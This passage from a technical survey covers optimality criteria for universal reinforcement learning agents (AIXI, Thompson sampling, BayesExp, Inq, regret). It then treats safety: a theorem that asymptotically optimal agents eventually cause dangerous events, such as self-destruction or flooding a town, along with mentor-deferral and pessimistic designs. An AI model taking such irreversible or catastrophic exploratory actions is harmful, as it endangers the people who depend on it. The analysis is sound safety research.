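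Pareto optimality can still rule out policies when the class of environments is small enough. In the three lever environments from the discussion of intelligence scores, "always right" has values of 0.25, 0 and 1. A policy that pulls right until it first gets no reward, and pulls left from then on, has values of about 0.497, 0.99 and 1. "Always right" is therefore not Pareto optimal in this class. It is Pareto optimal in the larger class because that class contains its buddy environments. A buddy environment needs only finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is already trivial in classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments.

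### Four forms of asymptotic optimality

The other approach is to ask whether an agent eventually learns to act well. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $h_{<t}$ the first $t-1$ steps of the history that policy $\pi$ actually produces in it. The agent's shortfall at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}).$$

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy starting from the same point, so earlier losses don't count. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if its shortfall goes to zero in every environment in that class. Histories can be random, so this convergence can be defined in several ways.

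| Form | Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1 | In a single run, the agent almost surely ends up staying as close to the optimum as one likes |
| In mean | $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \to 0$ | The shortfall at step $t$, averaged over many runs, shrinks to zero |
| In probability | $\mathbb{P}[\Delta_t > \varepsilon] \to 0$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$ | At a late step, a noticeable shortfall is unlikely |
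| Weak | $\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\Delta_k \to 0$ with probability 1 | In a single run, the average shortfall over the agent's life so far almost surely shrinks to zero |

Convergence in mean and convergence in probability are equivalent here because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1. If the shortfall exceeds 0.01 with probability at most 0.01, its mean is at most 0.02. Conversely, if its mean is 0.0001, it exceeds 0.01 with probability at most 0.01.

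Strong asymptotic optimality implies the other forms, but the weak form and convergence in mean do not imply each other. A shortfall of 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all other steps, satisfies the weak form but does not converge to zero in mean. The reverse happens if the agent's life is divided into blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and the shortfall is 1 throughout the $n$-th block with probability $1/n$, independently of the other blocks, and 0 otherwise. The expected shortfall then goes to zero, but almost surely infinitely many blocks have shortfall 1. At the end of each such block, the average shortfall over all steps so far is above one half, so the weak form fails.

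### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter wrote in his 2005 book, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", and he conjectured that AIXI satisfies the weak form in all computable environments. Orseau (2010) refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. His result covers agents with infinite horizons and any prior fixed in advance, so it holds for every choice of universal machine.

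Leike's version of the proof uses an environment $\mu$ with two actions. Action $\beta$ always gives a reward of 1/2. Action $\alpha$ sends the agent down a corridor without rewards, after which it faces the same choice again. If the agent enters at step $t$, the corridor is long enough that only a fraction $1/t$ of the agent's discount weight remains at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the corridor is 459 steps long at $t = 100$ and 917 steps long at $t = 10{,}000$. The best policy in $\mu$ never enters the corridor.

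AIXI enters the corridor only finitely often, so after some step $t_0$ it takes $\beta$ forever. Suppose instead that it entered infinitely often. At each entry, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's estimate of this value would approach the true value, so its estimates at those steps would approach zero. But its estimate is always at least $w_\mu/2$. The environment $\mu$ is deterministic and predicts every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below the prior weight $w_\mu$, and AIXI could always choose to keep taking $\beta$, which is worth 1/2 in $\mu$. For example, if $w_\mu$ is 1/1000, the estimate never falls below 1/2000, whereas a visit to the corridor after step 10,000 is worth at most 1/10,000.

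Consider a second environment that behaves like $\mu$ up to step $t_0$, after which $\alpha$ gives reward 1 at every step. AIXI produces the same history in both environments, so it keeps taking $\beta$ and gets 1/2 instead of 1 at every step after $t_0$. This constant shortfall rules out even the weak form. Orseau named this the "good enough effect". AIXI may explore for a long time before it settles, whereas an agent with a dogmatic prior may never explore. The environment in which AIXI fails is contrived, since it changes just after AIXI stops exploring.

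### Limits for all agents

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any other agent could do better. They proved three negative results for deterministic policies in deterministic computable environments. Each proof assumes a policy is asymptotically optimal, then builds an environment that the policy cannot distinguish from one it already handles.

No computable policy satisfies even the weak form, and this result has the shortest proof. Given a computable policy $\pi$, let the environment give reward 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one $\pi$ would take, and 0 otherwise. The environment is computable because a program can run $\pi$ to check. There, $\pi$ always gets reward 0, while another policy gets 1 at every step. The proof does not cover incomputable policies, because the environment built from one would be incomputable too. It also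 does not cover programs with access to random numbers, because the environment cannot predict their next action. Lattimore and Hutter add that such an environment is about as complex as the policy that fails in it, so it matters mainly in an adversarial world. A world containing an opponent that also learns could be an example.

The second result is that no deterministic policy satisfies the strong form under any computable discount. Suppose the action "up" always gives 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", since each run would lower its value. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the remaining weight, so after some step $T$ the policy never takes "down" 29 times in a row. Now suppose the environment changes after $T$ so that 29 consecutive choices of "down" unlock a reward of 1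 for every later "down". The policy never unlocks this reward, so its value stays at 1/2 or less, while a policy that always takes "down" has a value of about 3/4.

The third result is that no deterministic policy, computable or not, satisfies the weak form for far-sighted agents with the discount $\gamma_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}$. At step $t$, half of the remaining weight lies beyond step $2t$. To rule out a late reward of this kind, an agent must explore from step $t$ to step $2t$, and it must do this again and again. By the end of each exploration, the agent has spent half of all its steps on it, so the average shortfall cannot shrink to zero. A policy that stops exploring in this way misses a reward that only such exploration would unlock. Lattimore later proved the same result for any discount whose effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

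The requirement underlying all of this, as Leike puts it, is that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, and for an entire effective horizon each time. If it stops exploring, it may miss a later change in the environment. If it explores too briefly each time, it may stop just before a reward that would have justified exploring.

### Agents that keep exploring

Despite the negative results, the weak form can still be satisfied under a shorter horizon. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that satisfies it with probability 1 in all deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. The agent keeps a list of all these environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step $t$, it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/t$, and for about $\log t$ steps it chooses each action by tossing a coin.

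Once an environment fails to fit the history, it never fits again, and the true environment always fits. So the agent can move down the list only finitely many times, and it settles on some environment $\nu$. Suppose the optimal policy for $\nu$ kept falling noticeably short in the true environment. Then infinitely many bursts would begin at moments when acting optimally for the true environment would contradict $\nu$. In each burst, the coin tosses have a fixed positive chance of reproducing the optimal actions. Eventually they would do so and $\nu$ would be ruled out, which contradicts the assumption that the agent had settled on it. The agent also loses little reward to the bursts, as they take up only about a hundred of the first million steps on average.

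This agent starts from a list instead of a prior, and its guarantee holds for any order of the list. But the guarantee gives no bound on speed. To rule out an average shortfall of 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.99, the proof uses bursts of 368 steps, which first occur when the step number has about 160 digits.

Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis introduced BayesExp, which adds exploration to AIXI. BayesExp measures information gain as the fall in the entropy (uncertainty, in bits) of its weights. If the agent expects some policy to gain more than $\varepsilon_t$ over the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, it follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would and checks again. The threshold $\varepsilon_t$ slowly falls to zero.

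The same bandit with a dogmatic prior for arm A shows the effect. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the ordinary mixture is certain that arm B gives 0.9, one pull of B reveals whether the threat is real and gains about 0.44 bits. AIXI never pulls B, but BayesExp does as soon as its threshold is below 0.44 bits, sees the reward of 0.9 and stops believing the threat. Exploration has to be measured by information about the environment. Leike describes a related agent that seeks unpredictable percepts instead, and it performs badly in random environments because it is repeatedly drawn to noise.

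BayesExp satisfies the weak form in any countable class of environments, including random ones, if the horizon never shrinks and $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ becomes negligible compared with $t$. The second condition keeps exploration to a negligible share of the agent's time. If the prior has an entropy of $C$ bits, the agent can expect to gain at most $C$ bits of information over its life, and so to go through at most about $C/\varepsilon_t$ phases that each gain more than $\varepsilon_t$. Each phase lasts $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, so exploration takes about $C\,H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ steps. For a discount factor of 0.99, $\varepsilon_t = 1/\ln t$ and $C = 10$, this is about 36,000 of the first million steps. A suitable threshold exists whenever the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. BayesExp is not computable, but Leike's thesis also gives a weakly asymptotically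 optimal agent that a program can approximate ever more closely.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandit problems in 1933, explores without using a measure of information. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for one effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, then draws again. Leike proved that this policy is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments. His proof needs no condition on how the horizon grows.

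If the sampled environment predicts more reward than the agent receives, the shortfall is evidence against it. If it predicts too little, following its optimal policy may not expose the error, because the true environment may behave exactly as predicted along that path. But the agent sometimes draws an environment whose optimal policy does well in the true one, and the high rewards are then evidence against the pessimistic environments. The agent keeps drawing such environments because the true environment's posterior weight almost surely does not shrink to zero. This argument is enough for deterministic environments. In random ones, a bad result may be bad luck, so Leike's proof instead relies on the fact that the predictions of the individual environments and of the mixture merge along the history the agent produces.

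In the dogmatic bandit, the agent draws the punishing environment with probability 10/11 and pulls arm A. With probability 1/11 it draws the ordinary mixture, pulls B and finds that the threat is false. The chance that it is still on A after 50 draws, or about 23,000 steps at 459 steps per draw, is below 1%. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it would need about 1,000 draws on average, or some 460,000 steps. The prior still determines how long the agent takes to reach its eventual behaviour, though no longer what that behaviour is.

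Thompson sampling does not satisfy the strong form. In Leike's counterexample, one action gives 1/2 at every step, and a detour might lead to a better reward. The agent must take the detour infinitely often to keep checking. After the first step, turning back would mean one step without reward and completing the detour means two, but the agent completes it because it has committed to the sampled policy. Each time, its shortfall after that first step is at least $(\gamma-\gamma^2)/2$, which is 0.125 for $\gamma = 0.5$. Thompson sampling still converges in mean, because these detours become ever less likely.

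Extra exploration can also reduce reward in the short run. Leike considers 101 arms, of which the first always gives $1-\varepsilon$. Exactly one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a discount factor of 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent with equal weights pulls the first arm and loses 0.1 in total over 100 steps. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 50. After that it loses nothing, while the Bayes-optimal agent keeps losing 0.001 per step, so their total losses are equal after about 50,000 steps.

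### Inq and AIQI

Leike expected that Thompson sampling could achieve the strong form if it drew a new environment at every step, under strong assumptions about the discount. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter proved that another agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), achieves it. Inq explores at random, and is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn from exploring. Its value converges to the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded, as it is under geometric discounting.

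The example with "up" and "down" shows how randomness gets around the impossibility for deterministic policies. Suppose an agent takes "down" with probability $1/\ln t$ at each step, independently of its earlier choices. Its shortfall is then at most $1/(2\ln t)$ at every step, even partway through a run of "down" actions. Yet it almost surely takes "down" 29 times in a row infinitely often, so there is no last run after which the environment could change without the agent finding out. If the horizon grew without limit, the runs would have to grow too, and they could eventually stop occurring.

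The waiting times are again enormous. At step one million, the chance that the next 29 actions are all "down" is about one in $10^{33}$. An agent that chooses its expeditions for their expected information, as Inq does, does not have to rely on chance in this way, but the guarantee still sets no limit on the waiting time.

Kim and Lee's agent AIQI (2026) has no model of the environment. It uses universal induction to predict the rewards that follow its actions, and chooses actions based on these predictions. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI satisfies a slightly relaxed version of the strong form, in which the shortfall eventually stays below a chosen $\varepsilon$ with probability 1. They assume that the agent's prior contains a grain of truth, which means it gives positive weight to the correct predictor.

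### Regret and recovery

Asymptotic optimality takes the agent's current position as given. Regret counts everything the agent has lost since the start, without discounting:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big].$$

Researchers usually call a problem learnable if some agent's regret is sublinear, which means that its regret per step goes to zero. No agent can guarantee this in general environments. For example, in one environment the first action "left" may lead to heaven and "right" to hell, while a second environment swaps the two. If an agent doesn't know which environment it is in and chooses wrongly, it loses a reward of 1 at every later step. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, its expected regret over $m$ steps is $m/2$ in both environments.

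The guarantee returns if the agent can make up for its mistakes. Leike calls an environment recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi\Big|\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0.$$

The formula compares an agent that has acted optimally until step $t$ with one that has followed the worst possible policy until then, assuming both act optimally afterwards. In a recoverable environment, the difference in their prospects goes to zero as $t$ grows.

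Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount as well as on the environment. Suppose an agent can repair any mistake in 10 steps without reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, those steps have 9.6% of the remaining weight at any age, so a late mistake loses as much value as an early one and the environment is not recoverable. Under the discount $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the effective horizon grows, and the same 10 steps have about 5% of the weight at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step one million. If the horizon grows without limit, an environment with finitely many states is recoverable when some policy can always lead the agent back, even if the agent sees the states only in part.

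Leike proved that in a recoverable environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. The discount must be positive at every step and never increase, and the horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. Recoverability ensures that the agent's position at a late step is nearly as good as that of any rival. Asymptotic optimality ensures that from there the agent earns nearly the best value available. So from some step $t_0$ onward, no rival's expected discounted reward exceeds the agent's by more than $\varepsilon$. Combining these comparisons for all starting points turns discounted rewards into plain sums and gives

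$$R_m \leq t_0 + \varepsilon(m - t_0 + 1) + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,H_m(\varepsilon).$$

In a recoverable environment such as a bandit, with a discount factor of 0.99, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $t_0 = 10{,}000$, the regret over a million steps is at most about 20,400, or 2% of the maximum. The last term of the bound, which is 468 here, accounts for the steps near $m$ whose consequences fall after $m$. If the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, this term would be a constant fraction of $m$ and the bound would be useless.

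Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in recoverable environments. However, sublinear regret does not imply asymptotic optimality in mean. In a bandit with one arm that gives 1 and one that gives 0, a policy that pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses just 20 rewards in the first million steps. Its regret is sublinear, but it is not asymptotically optimal in mean because its shortfall is at least $1-\gamma$ at each of those steps.

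Without recoverability, even the best discounted policy can have linear regret. Suppose the agent must choose once between a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps followed by nothing, and nothing for 100 steps followed by 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the early reward has a value of 0.63 and the late one 0.37. An agent that knows the environment perfectly therefore takes the early reward, and its regret after $m \geq 200$ steps is $m - 200$.

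### Where plain Bayesian agents succeed

AIXI fails in the class of all computable environments, but Hutter showed that a Bayesian agent can succeed in the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. His result rests on a more general theorem. Suppose there are policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ such that the shortfall of $\pi_t$ at step $t$ goes to zero in every environment of the class, on the history that the Bayesian agent produces. Then the Bayesian agent's shortfall goes to zero too.

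The proof compares averages. At any history $h$ of $t-1$ steps, the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ has the highest weighted average value, so its weighted shortfall is no larger than that of $\pi_t$:

$$w(\mu\mid h)\big(V^*_\mu(h) - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu(h)\big) \leq \sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\big(V^*_\nu(h) - V^{\pi_t}_\nu(h)\big).$$

The right-hand side goes to zero by assumption. The weight of the true environment almost surely does not, so the Bayesian agent's shortfall must go to zero.

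In an ergodic Markov decision process, $\pi_t$ can ignore the history, explore everything from scratch, and then use what it has found. This exploration takes a fixed number of steps for a given level of confidence, so its share of the horizon goes to zero if the horizon grows without limit. Under the discount $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, for example, 1,000 steps of exploration starting at step ten billion carry half a percent of the remaining weight. The Bayesian agent need not explore this way, as long as it does at least as well, on average, as a policy that does.

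The theorem does not apply when the horizon is bounded, and a dogmatic prior can then trap the agent again. An ergodic environment cannot withhold rewards forever, but it can do so for 10,000 steps, and an agent with a horizon of 459 steps cannot tell the difference. The theorem also does not cover the class of all computable environments, where Leike and Hutter note that no policies of the required kind exist.

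### The criteria side by side

Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only criterion on his list that does not depend on a prior and that some agents meet and others don't. The table also includes a stricter standard he considers, "probably approximately correct" learning, which sets a time by which the agent must be close to the optimum with high probability. Another defect of all forms of asymptotic optimality is that an agent stuck in hell counts as optimal, because it could do nothing better there.

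| Criterion | Agents that meet it | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 at every step | None in most environments | Impossible wherever no action gives 1 |
| Optimal in the true environment from the start | Only agents that already know the environment | Leaves nothing to learn |
| Pareto optimality | Every policy | Does not distinguish between agents |
| Balanced Pareto optimality, or the highest Legg–Hutter score | AIXI with the same prior | Depends on the prior |
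| Probably approximately correct | None known for all computable environments | Probably impossible in so large a class |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Inq with a bounded horizon; AIQI to within $\varepsilon$ | No deterministic policy meets it; no deadline |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean or in probability | Thompson sampling | Large mistakes become rare but may never stop; no deadline |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | BayesExp, if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age | Allows infinitely many large mistakes; no deadline |
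| Sublinear regret | Thompson sampling in recoverable environments | Impossible to guarantee where there are traps |

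## Asymptotic optimality as a safety property

An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as any policy could from its position, so no false belief can keep reducing its reward by a noticeable amount. This would solve the problem of the dogmatic prior, as Thompson sampling and BayesExp do in the bandit. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal for any prior that has finite entropy and gives every environment in the class a positive weight. A designer could then choose the universal machine carelessly and let the agent's experience correct the consequences. That would help because nobody has found a rule that separates good machines from bad ones.

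Leike and Hutter doubt that even weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion, because an agent can satisfy it by walking into a trap. BayesExp also has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Two levers and one fatal pull

The two levers from the discussion of invariance show both problems. The left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The right one leads to a reward of 1 forever in the open environment and 0 forever in the shut one, where the 0 now stands for the agent's destruction.

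An agent that might never pull the right lever in the open environment fails every form of asymptotic optimality, because in the runs where it never does, it gets 1/2 at every step when it could get 1. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore eventually pull the right lever with probability 1. Until that pull, the shut environment produces the same percepts, and the agent chooses each action with the same probability. So it pulls the right lever in the shut environment too, and the pull destroys it.

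This satisfies the criterion because nothing better is achievable after the fatal pull. A policy that pulls the right lever at the first step satisfies even the strong form in both environments. A policy that always pulls left keeps getting a reward of 1/2 in both and fails the criterion.

Being nearly certain that the right lever is fatal only delays the pull. At a discount factor of 0.99, Thompson sampling pulls it after about 46,000 steps on average if it is 99% sure, and after about 460 million steps if it is 99.9999% sure. BayesExp expects to gain only 0.08 bits of information from the pull if it is 99% sure, so with the threshold $1/\ln t$ it waits until about step 240,000. If it is 99.9999% sure, it waits until the step number has about 20,000 digits.

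A designer might use such delays to postpone all exploration. With the same discount factor, an agent that leaves the right lever alone for its first 459 steps risks at most 0.005 of its starting value. The loss looks small only because discounting gives almost no weight to later steps, and anyone who still depends on the agent at step 460 could lose everything it provides.

People face the same choice. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe how one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge benefit and could never find out.

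### The theorem on destruction and incapacitation

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's 2020 theorem extends the dilemma from two levers to general environments. An event, in their terms, is any set of infinite histories, such as all those in which something destroys the agent. A context is a set of finite histories that a program can recognize, such as those that end with the agent at the edge of a cliff. They call an event $E$ accessible infinitely often if there are

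- a context that occurs infinitely often,
- a computable deterministic policy,
- a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

such that following the policy for $k$ steps from that context brings about $E$ with probability above $\varepsilon$. If no such combination exists, the event becomes inaccessible. Roughly, there comes a time after which the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause $E$ with even a small fixed probability.

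The theorem shows that, with probability 1, every event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is counted as destroyed in the first case and incapacitated in the second. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of destruction open. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, that percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions, or even that a particular person, on reading the history, would very probably agree that something had destroyed the agent. The theorem covers all these definitions because it holds for any event.

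A second theorem covers weak asymptotic optimality, but only if the opportunity recurs in a positive share of all steps. A weakly optimal agent can therefore avoid both outcomes if its dangerous opportunities become rare enough.

Both theorems rest on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption. In the true environment $\mu$, the agent's value must not come arbitrarily close to 1 again and again:

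$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

The assumption still allows individual rewards of 1 to occur infinitely often. It matters because an agent that already gets nearly the maximum reward has almost nothing to gain from further experiments. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explore enough for the conclusion to hold without the assumption.

Most of the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose the agent returns to the cliff infinitely often but jumps only three times. Consider an environment $\nu$ that copies $\mu$ until the fourth jump and gives a reward of 1 forever after it. This environment is computable, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal there too. Since the agent never jumps a fourth time, its history in $\nu$ is the same as in $\mu$. On each of the infinitely many later visits to the cliff, the best achievable value in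 $\nu$ is 1, but the agent's value is below 1 by a fixed margin, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The same argument rules out any other finite number of jumps.

For a course of action that takes $m$ steps, the proof is by induction. An agent that completes the first $m-1$ steps infinitely often is infinitely often one step away from the imagined reward, so it must also take the last step infinitely often.

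The theorem holds because, if destruction stays accessible, the agent follows the dangerous policy infinitely often, and each attempt destroys it with probability above $\varepsilon$. The chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this chance falls below 1% after 459 attempts.

Under the dogmatic prior, the agent expects hell if it deviates from its policy. The environment $\nu$ has the reverse effect, because the agent cannot rule out heaven after one more jump. The class of all computable environments contains both kinds of environment. A designer could exclude those like $\nu$ so that the agent may stop jumping, but that assumes in advance that jumping will never be worthwhile.

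The word "incapacitated" covers more than harm. If someone builds a fence around the only cliff, the agent can no longer be destroyed and so counts as incapacitated, though it is no worse off. If nothing could ever destroy the agent, the theorem holds trivially. Cohen and colleagues accept that a chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but argue that this inability would mean a huge loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction. That seems right for an agent that has damaged itself or ended up locked in, but is less clear for one whose surroundings other people have made safe.

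### Why a designer might not want the property

The event $E$ can be something other than the agent's own destruction, such as the flooding of a town below a dam that the agent controls. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and keeps having opportunities to open the gates, it will eventually flood the town with probability 1.

Critics of the property had already argued informally in 2015 that an agent must at some point try every course of action to converge on optimal behaviour whatever its prior, including actions it expects to kill it or do something worse. It can count on surviving only in a world where nothing it can do is fatal. On this view, the remedy is again a better prior, one that would make the agent explore, or not explore, in ways people would find reasonable.

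AIXI's habit of giving up exploration then looks less like a defect, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable in light of their theorem. In their example, one action always gives 1/2, while the other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent's prior gives probability 1/2 to the second action never giving 1, and spreads the rest over possible starting steps, with less weight on later ones. The discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give 1 is then 102/103. Another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should stop.

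Stopping is right if that prior is sensible. An agent with a dogmatic prior makes the same kind of calculation, but it stops before its first experiment and does much worse. So asymptotic optimality can correct a bad prior, but the exploration it requires is eventually fatal if fatal actions remain available. An agent that can decline to explore avoids this risk but keeps any errors in its prior. Researchers have made several proposals for an intermediate guarantee.

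### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor, such as a human or an existing program that people trust. Mentee has one prior over environments and another over the policies the mentor might be following, both with finite entropy. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn about the environment or the mentor's policy by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. When it chooses for itself, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs, as AIXI does.

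If Mentee's effective horizon is bounded, then with probability 1 its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and in the limit the value of its policy is at least that of the mentor's policy. The first result follows from finite entropy. If the probability of deferring kept returning to some fixed positive level, Mentee would gain information without limit, but it has only a finite amount to gain. Once there is little left to learn from the mentor, Mentee's estimate of what the mentor would earn is nearly correct, so it would notice if its own plans were worse and would imitate the mentor.

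A mentor can thus refute a dogmatic prior whenever the mentor departs from the policy the prior favours. In the bandit, a mentor who sometimes pulls arm B shows Mentee that B leads to 0.9 and not to hell. Delayed threats defeat a learning phase of fixed length, but they don't work here because Mentee keeps deferring for as long as it expects to learn something. But if the mentor never pulls B, the prior may keep Mentee on A forever.

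The guarantee does not make Mentee safe. In the lever example, the universal machine that leads AIXI to pull the right lever also leads Mentee to pull it as soon as Mentee acts for itself, even if the mentor has never touched that lever. If the true environment is the shut one, this destroys Mentee. The result about matching the mentor still holds because it compares what each would earn from Mentee's current position, and the mentor would also earn 0 from there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee may destroy itself through poor generalization when it acts on its own beliefs.

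The tests of Mentee used AIXIjs, with the same maze size and planning depth as Aslanides's. Dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap received −30 per step forever. The agents initially considered an empty square, a wall, a dispenser and a trap equally likely at each position. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random.

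Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor, while deferring to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. One step in a trap loses as much reward as 40 steps at a dispenser earn on average, so the comparison depended mainly on which agents avoided traps. Only Mentee had help from a mentor who knew where every trap was. Cohen and colleagues also did not include a plain Bayesian agent, which might have avoided many of the traps by exploring less. The experiment shows that Mentee can learn from a safe but aimless mentor and outperform it, but it did not test a mentor who is wrong about the dangers.

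### Pessimism about untested actions

The danger that remains in Mentee comes from what it does when it acts for itself. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the expected value with a worst case. At each step, their agent ranks environments by current weight and keeps the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds a fixed share $\beta$, such as 95%. Write $\mathcal M^\beta$ for this set. The agent follows the policy

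$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta} V^\pi_\nu(h),$$

which does best if the least favourable environment in the set is the true one. The set cannot include every environment. Some computable environment leads to hell whatever the agent does, so every policy would have a worst-case value of 0.

The agent can also defer to a mentor. To decide whether to defer, it samples one environment and one model of the mentor according to their current weights. It defers if the mentor's value in that sample exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is 0. As with Mentee, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation.

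In the two-lever example, a 95% pessimist keeps both environments in its set when their weights are 2/3 and 1/3, whichever is more probable. The right lever has a worst-case value of 0 and the left one 1/2, so the agent does not pull the right lever on its own. The one-bit difference that decided AIXI's action therefore no longer matters, but a ten-bit difference in favour of the open environment still does, because it gives that environment a weight of 1024/1025, or about 99.9%. Even a 99% pessimist then leaves out the shut environment and pulls the right lever.

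Cohen and Hutter turn this caution into a theorem about unprecedented events. Let $E$ be an event that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory, and let the agent's class contain every environment that a program can simulate within related limits. The true environment must be in this class, and every reward the agent actually receives must be at least some positive amount. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, except possibly at a step where the mentor chooses the action, is then at least

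$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w_\mu}, \qquad c_E = \frac{w_{\mu_E}}{w_\mu}.$$

Here $\mu_E$ is a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives reward 0 forever after. Leike used the same device to extend the dogmatic prior, with "the agent departs from $\pi$" in place of "$E$ happens". Because the two environments predict the same percepts until $E$ happens, experience up to that point never changes the ratio of their weights. While the twin remains in the agent's set, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent prefers some other action, or defers if every action has a worst-case value of 0. The twin could drop out of the set only if the weight of the true environment fell too far. The chance of that weight ever falling to a tenth of its starting value, for example, is at most one in ten.

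A dogmatic prior needs to give a large weight to one threat. A threat matters to a pessimist once its weight exceeds $1-\beta$, and the class contains a suitable threat for every event that meets the conditions. If the designers trust the mentor never to cause some catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it either, even if nobody can describe the catastrophe in advance.

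The amount of pessimism needed depends on the prior. The product $c_E w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the twin. If this is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be at most one in a hundred million. On a machine that needs ten more bits to describe the twin, the requirement is about a thousand times stricter. Cohen and Hutter reply that starting with many mentor-led steps could in practice make the weight of the true environment quite large. But these steps do not change $c_E$, because mentor-led data without the event fit both environments equally well. If $c_E$ is 1/1000, $1-\beta$ must be at most one in 100,000 even after the agent has learned everything else about its world. No value of $\beta$ gives the guarantee for all events at once, since the twins for more complicated events have ever smaller weights. Designers who cannot describe the catastrophe cannot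 work out which value of $\beta$ they need.

The theorem covers beneficial new events as well as harmful ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave both the first cure for a disease and the first disaster to its mentor. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar matters. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 and tails 1/2. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the pessimistic agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains in practice, because people often overlook patterns that an ideal reasoner would be 99% sure were real. Their argument for this is informal, and they have no efficient algorithm for the agent outside very simple classes of environments.

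### Assuming that mistakes are recoverable

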